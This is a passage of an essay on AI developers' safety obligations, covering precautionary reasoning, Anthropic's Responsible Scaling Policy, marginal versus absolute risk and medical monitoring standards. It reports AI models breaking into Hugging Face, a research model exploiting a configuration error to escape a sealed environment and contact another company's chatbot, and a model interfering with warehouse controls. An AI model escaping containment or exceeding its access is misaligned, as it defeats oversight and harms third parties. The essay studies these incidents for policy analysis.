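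Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe also endangers the patients who need it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on one danger at a time. The strong form is especially vulnerable to this objection because, as Sunstein notes in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, it isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage. The weak form avoids the problem, but Sunstein considers it trivial, since nobody sensible demands certainty before taking precautions.

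Both parts of this criticism have drawn replies. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a way to make companies research the risks of their products before anyone gets hurt, and denies that it requires them to eliminate all risk. This is an attractive way to handle developers who would rather not know the risks, but somebody still has to decide how much proof is enough. As for the weak form, governments and companies have often treated missing proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reads it as a rule against choosing decision procedures that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A developer that refused to act on a danger until someone could calculate its probability would break that rule.

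Steel answers Sunstein's main objection with proportionality, which means that a precaution should match how plausible and how severe the threat is. He divides proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement. A rule against anything that might cause deaths fails consistency if delay might cause deaths too, so a developer would need a rule that favours either delaying or going ahead.

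These requirements help only if people can agree on how bad the possible harms are. A critical review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe or how to compare a health disaster with an economic one. The reviewer also worries that Steel would count the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would write the reports and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to them. A developer could make that mistake if its testers exaggerated a danger to be safe and its release committee then added its own safety margin.

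The philosopher Jonathan Birch developed a precautionary approach to deciding which animals can suffer. In *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), he accepts that a single credible sign of sentience may sometimes call for urgent investigation instead of immediate protection. Similarly, an AI developer could urgently investigate a weak warning rather than ignore it or stop the release.

### Three checks

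Three invented examples make the accounts easier to compare. The first is a two-day check that no company runs. It costs $200,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing break-ins that would cost 25 businesses $2 million each.

A second check would delay a medical model by three months. The model helps doctors recognise sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and would save 50 lives a month. It may also have a flaw that would disable equipment at other hospitals and kill 1,000 people. Testers put the chance of the flaw at 5%, and the check would certainly find it.

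The last is the $12 million check against a disaster, but this time nobody has any idea how much it would lower the risk.

| | Two-day check | Medical model | Check against a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Run it | Release now, if the only alternative is to wait | No answer without a guess at the odds |
| Contractualism and rights | Run it | Depends on who bears the risk | Probably run it |
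| Weak precautionary principle | Doubt is no excuse for skipping it | Doubt about the flaw is no excuse for ignoring it | Doubt is no excuse for skipping it |
| Strong precautionary principle | No release without proof of safety | Forbids both release and delay | No release without proof of safety |
| Proportionality | Run it | Limited release during the check | Test the check first |

The two-day check is worth its $200,000 cost because it prevents an expected loss of $500,000. Contractualists should agree, since the company's loss also falls on individuals. Divided among a million shareholders, the $200,000 comes to 20 cents each, while each business has an expected loss of $5 if 100,000 are exposed. A shareholder could hardly insist on imposing a $5 expected loss on a stranger to save 20 cents. The strong precautionary principle is harder to apply because it also demands proof of safety,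 which a two-day check can't supply.

Delaying the medical model would result in 150 deaths and prevent an expected 50, so releasing it now has the higher expected value. Contractualists also need to know who bears the risks. If the hospitals buying the model serve ten million people, the delay deprives each of them of a 15 in a million chance of being saved. If the flaw threatens the same ten million, it exposes each to a 5 in a million chance of death, and they would all be better off with the model. But if it threatens one million other people, each of them faces a 50 in a million chance of death and doesn't benefit from the model. Each would then have a stronger complaint against release than any patient has against delay, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

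The developer would also be causing deaths by releasing the product but failing to prevent them by waiting, and many people think that causing harm is worse. Steel rejects this distinction as a defence of precautionary regulation, because a government that restricts a product is itself acting. But a company that delays its own product isn't blocking someone else's, as a regulator does, so the distinction gives the developer some extra reason to wait.

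A developer applying proportionality has reason to look for a third option, such as letting hospitals use the model under supervision, with no connection to outside networks, while the check runs. If that saved 120 of the 150 lives and removed the danger to other hospitals, 30 people would still die, fewer than the 50 expected deaths from an immediate full release. Expected value would therefore also favor the limited release, provided someone had thought to include it among the options. Doctors could also report problems nobody had thought to test for. Engineers tested air bags on dummies of many sizes before air bags became widespread around 1990, but the bags still injured people, and engineers made them much safer by studying real accidents.

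The check against a disaster is the hardest case. Some philosophers interpret precaution as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a lake is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would in any case harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of treatment is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. By the same reasoning, the developer should skip its check, because the worst result is to pay for the check and have the disaster anyway.

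Another rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer. It compares each result with the best one available in the same circumstances. Someone who treats the lake can fall short by at most 5, and someone who does nothing by 7, so treatment is the better choice. A developer that ran a useless check would regret the $12 million far less than a disaster the check could have prevented. But this reasoning would support almost any check that someone imagined might prevent a disaster, including many useless ones. Proportionality adds the test of plausibility that the rule lacks. The developer could plant the suspected flaw in copies of the model and see how often the check finds it before deciding whether to spend the full amount.

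A developer has to justify its own contribution to the danger, even though contractualists may seem to have little reason to care about unlikely disasters when each person's share of the risk is tiny. A rich company would find it difficult to tell the people exposed that it had not even tried to find out whether the check worked. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, concludes that contractualism supports helping the global poor more strongly than funding work against existential risks. That conclusion is about which projects to fund, and a donor, unlike a developer, has usually not created the danger.

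### When experts disagree

In the medical example the testers agreed on 5%, but real experts might not. Lie, Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative effectiveness research*, distinguish between experts who agree that nobody knows which treatment is better and experts who hold confident but conflicting views. If half the experts on the medical model say 5% and half say 30%, and the developer has no reason to trust either group more, it should use the average, 17.5%, to calculate expected value. The expected number of deaths from the flaw then rises to 175. Waiting three months, which would lose 150 lives, is now better than an immediate full release, though the limited release is still better than both.

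The spread of expert opinion can matter as well as the average. Lie and colleagues imagine a patient choosing between two drugs. One expert thinks drug A causes serious side effects in 0.5% of patients and another thinks 3%. Their estimates for drug B are 2% and 1%. Lie and colleagues treat the choice as depending on the patient's attitude to risk, but drug B has both the lower average and the better worst case, so a cautious patient would choose it. Only someone willing to gamble on the 0.5% would choose A. A developer should look for options like drug B, which do tolerably well whichever experts are right.

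Contractualists care about which estimate a company could defend to the people it endangers. Oberdiek thinks that anyone who imposes a risk must describe it in the gravest way, which suggests planning for 30%. Simons questions how far this requirement should go. In the medical example, the patients waiting for the model could also ask for the gravest estimate of the harm delay would do them, so the rule cannot settle the matter by itself.

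Under the weak precautionary principle, disagreement among experts does not justify delaying cost-effective measures, but the developer must still decide which measures are worthwhile. Under the strong form, the developer would have to satisfy the pessimists before release, which comes close to giving the most pessimistic expert a veto. Under proportionality, a credible minority can trigger an investigation or a limited release but does not decide everything. This seems the most sensible response, particularly when the investigation is cheap. It also fits ordinary safety practice. An airline delays a flight on reasonable suspicion of an engine defect, although the same evidence would not justify publishing the defect as an established fact.

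The developer also has to decide whose opinions to count. Lie and colleagues would include professional societies and research groups at leading institutions, but would not assume that researchers who propose a trial are reliable judges of its risks. Their main example shows that official consensus isn't enough either. In 2002 American heart specialists recommended the drug clopidogrel for patients who could not take aspirin, and graded the evidence at the highest level. For patients with a history of stomach bleeding, the recommendation rested largely on a single trial designed to answer a different question. Some specialists in stomach bleeding thought that aspirin with an acid-suppressing drug would be safer. An ethics committee relied on the guideline and at first refused to approve a trial comparing the two treatments. Francis Chan, a co-author of the paper, eventually ran the trial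 and reported in 2005 that the aspirin combination was far better at preventing further bleeding.

Lie and colleagues conclude that the committee should have examined the range of expert opinion and the reasons for the disagreement, without necessarily siding with Chan. A developer's release committee should do the same, which means hearing from people outside the company as well as from those who built the model.

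### Whether accepted practice is an excuse

A developer that did too little may say that it did the same as every other company. This doesn't make the decision right, but it might make the people responsible less blameworthy. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), the philosopher Gideon Rosen considers a slave owner in the ancient Near East, where nobody questioned slavery. Slavery was wrong then too, but Rosen thinks we shouldn't blame the owner for keeping slaves unless he was to blame for not knowing it was wrong. An engineer who kept up with the research, asked sensible questions and never heard of a useful check has a similar excuse, and a stronger one if the whole industry had missed it.

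Michele Moody-Adams is much less willing to excuse people because of their culture. *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) argues that people often choose not to know what they could and should know. Executives do this when they tell their staff to get results and not to explain how. A developer does it when it avoids a check because it fears a bad score. It may also do it less deliberately, by never asking anyone to look for dangers its existing tests would miss. This is easier when other companies avoid the same question, but the developer is still to blame for its ignorance.

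Rosen and Moody-Adams disagree about how often ignorance is innocent, but a developer's managers would struggle to claim even Rosen's excuse for long. Unlike the slave owner, these managers work among people who argue publicly about whether the usual precautions are adequate. Developers also publish the limits of their own tests, as Anthropic did with its early evaluations and again after the 2026 break-ins. A company that knows its tests have gaps can't plead ignorance of the problem, though it may not know how to fix it. Not knowing how is a good excuse only while the company is seriously looking for a solution.

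Critics should still be glad that companies publish these admissions, because a company that hid the gaps would be harder to correct and deserve more blame. But disclosure doesn't make the risk acceptable to the warehouse owner, who has probably never read a system card and couldn't avoid the risk by reading one.

In *Responsibility and Reproach* (1989), Cheshire Calhoun discusses settings in which wrongdoing is normal and only a small group has worked out what is wrong with it. Her main examples are everyday sexist practices that feminists had begun to criticise. Many people who followed these practices may not have deserved blame, but if critics had always excused them, the practices would have gone on looking acceptable. Calhoun therefore thinks that reproach can be justified even when the person isn't blameworthy, because it teaches people what morality requires and gives them a reason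 to change. Likewise, an outside researcher can criticise a company for leaving out a check that no developer runs, and still not think badly of its engineers. The criticism would weaken the managers' excuse for leaving the check out of the next release.

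## Whether competitors' conduct lowers what a developer owes

A manager who skips a check because running it would let a rival gain two weeks is claiming that the rival's behaviour lowers what the company owes to everyone else. This is a bolder claim than relying on custom, where the manager skips the check because no other company runs it. Anthropic has worked out a version of the bolder claim in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and rewrote in February 2026.

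### From one promise to two columns

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It called the required sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic suspected no company could meet the higher levels alone, because they might require protecting a model from hostile states, and it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those levels applied.

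The 2023 version of the promise already had an exception, but GovAI notes that it let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it. The 2024 version made the exception much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer, malicious or not, was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

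Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It put what Anthropic plans to do, whatever other companies do, in one column of a table, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low in another. Anthropic kept this structure in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. In shortened form, the table looks like this:

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to show |
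|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat | The same for well-funded groups, probably with security good enough to resist most state hackers |
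| Sabotage important work while people rely on it | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the level of risk | The models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and test the models' behaviour | Neither states nor the company's own staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

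The left column describes what one company, Anthropic, plans to do, and the right column comes close to stating what care requires. Anthropic expects to meet the right-hand standard in the first and third rows but does not guarantee it. It makes no such prediction for the other two rows, so the gap between its plans and what it thinks safety requires is widest for the most dangerous models.

As GovAI explains, the larger change was to Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if its competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker protections and will raise them if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not, however, weaken any safeguard already in place.

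### What Anthropic would do in response to its rivals

Anthropic has made three further promises that depend on its competitors' conduct. The two most demanding apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

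The third promise covers individual safeguards. If a competitor has one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything. If a developer made the same promise and learned that the hacking exercise had greatly reduced one of the risks covered by its policy, it would have to try to adopt the exercise, but it could still release its next model before the exercise was ready.

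Neither promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one company is careless, although that is the situation Anthropic was worried about when it rewrote the policy. The promise to match careful competitors no longer holds if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has written that it would strongly consider pausing even where no promise applies, but it would not be breaking its word if it went ahead.

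To justify going ahead, Anthropic might appeal to marginal risk, the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk its models pose, whatever others do. Under the policy, a company report that relies on marginal risk while the danger from the industry as a whole is high must also cover how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected the decision, what good would come of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

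The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This makes it harder for two executives under commercial pressure to talk themselves into a release. But the policy sets no limit on absolute risk, so the directors and trustees could approve a model they all thought very dangerous if they also thought it made little difference.

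Other developers have given themselves similar discretion. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but a company can be more careful than a reckless rival and still take too little care. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was replacing the framework.

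In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some companies adopted them. It added that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set conditions it would have to meet before doing less.

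### The case for going on

Anthropic's main argument is that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

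A developer acting alone may also be unable to take some precautions. Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards alone in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost, but it doubts that it could do the same at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible" and expects companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

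Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, also thinks the old commitments gave Anthropic the wrong incentives. Finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, so there was pressure to find that it hadn't. The evidence was unclear enough for such pressure to affect the finding. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. More powerful models were available before such studies finished.

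Karnofsky expects a company that stopped on evidence like this to look alarmist, and some competitors to use the pause to raise money and recruit staff. He prefers goals that are ambitious but within reach. Anthropic met its goal for finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early, which gives his view some support.

These are good reasons for a company not to promise a pause years in advance, but they don't show that going ahead will be acceptable when the time comes. A doctor might sensibly refuse to promise always to get a second opinion before operating, since in an emergency, waiting could kill the patient. The doctor would still need a reason to operate without one when there is no emergency. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone could sometimes be right, and version 3.1 of the policy made it clearer that Anthropic is free to do so.

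### GovAI's change of mind

GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the commitment would have drawn public criticism and perhaps regulators' attention. A pause would also have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. GovAI doubts that a report would have the same effect if it conceded that the risk was too high but defended the release.

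Their other criticisms accept, for the sake of argument, that no company can solve the problem alone. In that case, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder than it has for strong regulation. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. And companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

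The researchers ended up more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that the company would abandon under pressure. If Anthropic had kept the commitment while planning to use the exception, it would have had a reason to understate how much risk its models added. GovAI also values the risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the promise to match better safeguards elsewhere. GovAI concludes that whether the new policy does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

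That is a reasonable judgment of the policy, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would be right to release a model that failed Anthropic's own right-hand column. GovAI compares a modest promise that Anthropic may keep with a strict one that it probably would have broken. Being honest about what it will do is better than breaking a promise, but it doesn't make the model any safer.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for its honesty but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. This is a serious problem for a company whose argument depends on coordination. In a second post on thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic presents the policy's industry-wide column as what it would take to keep the world safe, so by its own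 account anything less is not enough. Anthropic can correctly reply that the world would still not be safe if it were the only company to meet that standard, but meeting it would remove the part of the danger that comes from Anthropic.

### "Others will do it anyway"

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Someone who says this may be offering a justification for continuing, or only an excuse that lessens the blame.

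In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that seems to justify doing objectionable work if someone else would do it anyway. George, a chemist who cannot find work and has a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research much more enthusiastically. If only results matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important fact, that George would be the one doing the work.

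Even people who think George should take the job should hesitate to apply the same reasoning to a frontier developer. George would keep someone else out of the only job, and he would work slowly. A frontier developer that enters the race adds a competitor without keeping anyone out, and it has to work fast to stay competitive. Its presence makes the world safer only if the good it does through research, example and political influence outweighs the danger of its own models and the extra speed it forces on everyone else.

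A company may have to relax its standards to keep its influence, but that claim needs evidence, and executives are poor judges of whether it is true of their own company. Anthropic has some evidence of its influence. It points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since adopted filters like the ones it built against biological weapons. Those examples come from a period when Anthropic was promising more than its competitors, so they are better evidence that a company can lead by being strict than that it must relax its standards.

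The argument is no stronger as an excuse. Threats can excuse people who had no reasonable way out, and a junior engineer who would be replaced immediately if they refused has some claim to this excuse. But a board that decides in advance how it will respond to a competitor's carelessness has time to look for alternatives, and it can also choose to earn less.

American law is also wary of this sort of defence. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire had merged with another before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the railway could be liable if a fire started by its engine was a substantial element in causing the damage, even if the other fire would have burned the property anyway. Otherwise two careless people could each escape liability by blaming the other, and the victim would get nothing.

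### Two companies that each add a little

Marginal risk has the same weakness when several companies rely on it. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which could help a criminal make a biological weapon. If neither company installs good filters, the chance of a disaster in the next year is 11%. If only one does, the chance is 10%, because most criminals use the other model. If both do, it is 1%.

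| | Company B has no filters | Company B has filters |
|---|---|---|
| Company A has no filters | 11% | 10% |
| Company A has filters | 10% | 1% |

While neither Company A nor Company B has filters, each can truthfully report that its unprotected model adds only one percentage point to the danger. Together they could remove ten points by adding filters, which is eight more than the sum of the two figures they report.

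The companies can reach the wrong decision even if they count every dollar of harm to strangers. Suppose the disaster would cost $50 billion and filters would cost each company $600 million. A company that bought filters alone would prevent an expected loss of $500 million, so the filters don't seem worth buying. If both companies bought them, they would spend $1.2 billion to prevent an expected loss of $5 billion.

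Jonathan Glover made the moral point in 1975 with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The following week, worried that this is wrong, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the difference that any one bandit makes, but the villagers go just as hungry. A bandit can truthfully say that he took only one bean from each person, but that doesn't justify what he did.

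But on the same figures, once Company A has filters, Company B's lack of them adds nine points, worth $4.5 billion. Company B can no longer call its contribution small, and by its own reasoning it should install filters too. The first company to install filters therefore reduces risk by more than the one point it removes immediately, provided its competitor can see what it has done and really cares about marginal risk. This is the best argument for Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, and it also suggests that some company should be willing to go first.

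The result changes if a third company would never install filters and its model is as capable as the others and just as easy to get. Filters at the first two companies then achieve little, however well the two cooperate. A competitor's conduct can lower what a developer owes here, because the precaution no longer protects many people. But the developer has to show that the other model is a true substitute. A model that is six months behind or costs far more to use may not be, and the leading company is least able to make this argument.

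The argument also depends on the kind of danger. Criminals can switch from one model to another, so two unprotected models may be little worse than one. But if two companies each run an independent 10% risk that their own model will escape and cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, so each company adds nine points to the risk the other already poses. A break-in by a competitor's model also doesn't make the next break-in less harmful. The warehouse owner's food would have stayed cold if the developer's model had left the controls alone, whatever other companies' models were doing elsewhere.

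Small additions also accumulate. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and companies take turns releasing models that each add one percentage point to the existing risk. After ten releases the risk is 11%, though no single increase looked large. Each company measured its model against a level of risk that earlier releases, including its own, had helped create. Anthropic defines marginal risk by reference to the dangers "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but much of that danger is avoidable if the companies responsible are all waiting for one another to act first.

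Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring the company to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Readers can then see the 11% as well as the one point. The policy would be stronger if Anthropic also had to estimate the risk that would remain if every developer took the precautions in the right-hand column, which is 1% in the example. The difference would show the directors how much of the risk they were treating as other developers' responsibility.

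### When OpenAI stopped

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted important parts of its work without waiting for its competitors to do the same. These halts provide some evidence about how much a company would lose by stopping alone.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first pause, announced on 18 August. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. It did so because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in OpenAI's framework.

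Some training and testing continued during the pause under stricter security, while some restrictions lasted longer than two weeks. When OpenAI made the announcement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs involving Astra were waiting for safer systems. OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought great cost and delay. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

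OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. The leading companies did sign a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model had contacted another company's chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited outside access.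 After repairs, the company resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, and kept its frontier training off the live internet (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates and quotes the company's account).

In November OpenAI added that it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements were slowing its releases. It was still training and releasing frontier models. Evidently, a leading developer can stop for a week or two while its competitors continue and still keep its place among the leaders. This is enough to rebut the company's claim that it cannot spare two weeks for the hacking exercise.

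The two pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, are weaker evidence about longer delays. OpenAI's own models had caused the trouble, so the company had to consider its reputation and possible lawsuits as well as the public. It also had a fairly clear list of repairs and could expect to finish them. A company that paused for a year or more to protect its models from hostile states would risk far more, and no frontier developer has done so.

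Even if such a company were right that it could not build the protection alone, it could still choose whether to train or release the model without it. Its competitors' progress would explain why waiting was so expensive, but the company would have to give the people at risk a better reason why they should face possible harm to spare its shareholders that expense.

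## How an experimental check becomes routine: lessons from medicine

A check that only one AI developer runs today may be one that all its competitors run in a few years. Medicine has a much longer record of checks spreading this way. Usually someone invents a check, a few enthusiasts try it, and leading hospitals adopt it. A professional body then writes it into guidelines, insurers or regulators demand it, and courts come to expect it. The steps can happen in a different order, and many checks never go through them all. When leaving out the check becomes a fault depends on which standard of care one applies.

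| Stage | Judged by accepted practice | Judged by required care |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the check | No fault | Rarely a fault, since there is little evidence yet |
| A few practitioners try it | No fault | A fault if their results already show that it is worth the burden |
| Leading institutions adopt it | Seldom a fault elsewhere | A fault if the evidence is good and there is no reason to leave it out |
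| A professional body puts it in guidelines | A fault once most practitioners follow them | As before, but ignorance is now a poor excuse |
| Insurers or regulators demand it | Usually a fault | A breach of the rule, even if the check is useless |
| Courts expect it | A fault that may lead to damages | Still depends on whether the check works |

When a valuable check is at the second stage, a doctor who omits it may be giving too little care but deserve no blame, because few colleagues have heard of it. Courts sometimes require a check before the profession does, as the Washington Supreme Court did with the glaucoma test in *Helling v. Carey*.

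### Monitoring patients under anaesthesia

Patients under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe for themselves. If the breathing tube goes into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or a hose comes off the ventilator, the brain can run out of oxygen within minutes. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Harvard's self-insurance body wanted to know whether the worst accidents were preventable. Its questions led the anaesthesia department to set up a committee, which John Eichhorn chaired (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987, *From the Literature*).

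The committee issued its rules in 1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes them as mandatory, affordable and achievable in any setting, and expresses the hope that catching problems early would also slow the rise in lawsuits and premiums. In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted a national version. Someone qualified had to stay in the room throughout, record blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and keep checking the patient's breathing and circulation. Ventilators needed an alarm that sounded if a hose came loose. At first the society only encouraged pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin to measure oxygen in the blood, because many hospitals didn't have them yet, but it made them compulsory in 1989.

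In this case the insurer acted early, before any guideline existed. Both groups of anaesthetists chose to call their rules "standards of care", knowing that lawyers would use them. Eichhorn writes that a doctor who wilfully broke the rules and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. This slightly overstates the legal risk, since the patient would still have to prove that monitoring would have prevented the injury, but the risk gave reluctant anaesthetists a clear reason to comply. Most of their colleagues were already following similar routines.

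The evidence for the rules was thin. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) reports that the national committee relied on published research and insurers' case files. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, a later study of such files, found that the accidents reviewers thought extra monitors could have prevented cost 11 times as much as the others. But reviewers who know that a patient died may be too ready to believe that a monitor would have helped.

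Eichhorn also counted accidents before and after the rules. Islam and Auerbach report in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that Harvard's hospitals had 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in about a million cases between 1976 and 1988. Eight of them looked preventable, because the patient had not received enough air or oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the rules, but that could be due to chance. If nothing had changed, only two or three would have been expected in those last three years or so, and there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of seeing one or none.

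A later count with more patients showed a more than fivefold drop. Eichhorn is most impressed by the insurance premiums of Harvard's anaesthetists, which fell by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect, so accidents had probably become rarer or less serious. But the premiums don't show why, because anaesthetists also had better training and safer drugs, and the improvement had started earlier. One estimate put American deaths from general anaesthesia at about 5,000 a year in the 1970s, and another, published in 1985, was only about half as high.

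### The trial of 20,802 patients

Danish researchers published the largest trial of pulse oximeters in 1993, four years after American anaesthetists had made the devices compulsory. The researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviews the trial for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses and combines medical evidence. Staff diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with oximeters and 0.4% of the others, and they gave the monitored patients more oxygen. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and 1.1% died, compared with 1.0%. Even so, about 80% of the anaesthetists felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% thought it had helped them avoid a serious event.

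Pedersen and colleagues calculate that the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. Oximeters therefore probably do little to prevent the ordinary complications of surgery in well-run hospitals. But the Harvard rules were meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which happened to about one healthy patient in 91,000. At that rate, a group of 10,000 patients would have only about a one in nine chance of including a case. The Danish trial included some sicker patients, and seven deaths may have been connected with the anaesthetic, three among patients with oximeters and four among those without. These are also far too few to show whether oximeters prevent such deaths. Researchers would need well over a million patients in each group to confirm a fivefold drop in accidents as rare as Harvard's.

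Neither the accident counts nor the trial showed that oximeters save lives, so the case for making them routine has to depend on other reasons. Doctors understood how a lack of oxygen kills, and the device measured oxygen fairly directly. After a false alarm, the anaesthetist usually had only to check the tube or turn up the oxygen, while a missed warning could leave the patient dead or brain-damaged. However, staff could easily stop paying attention to frequent alarms. In one intensive care study, an alarm sounded every 37 minutes, and 72% of the alarms called for no change in treatment. Even so, a hospital that could get an oximeter in 1986 probably ought to have used it, although the national rules only encouraged this.

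### Monitoring babies during labour

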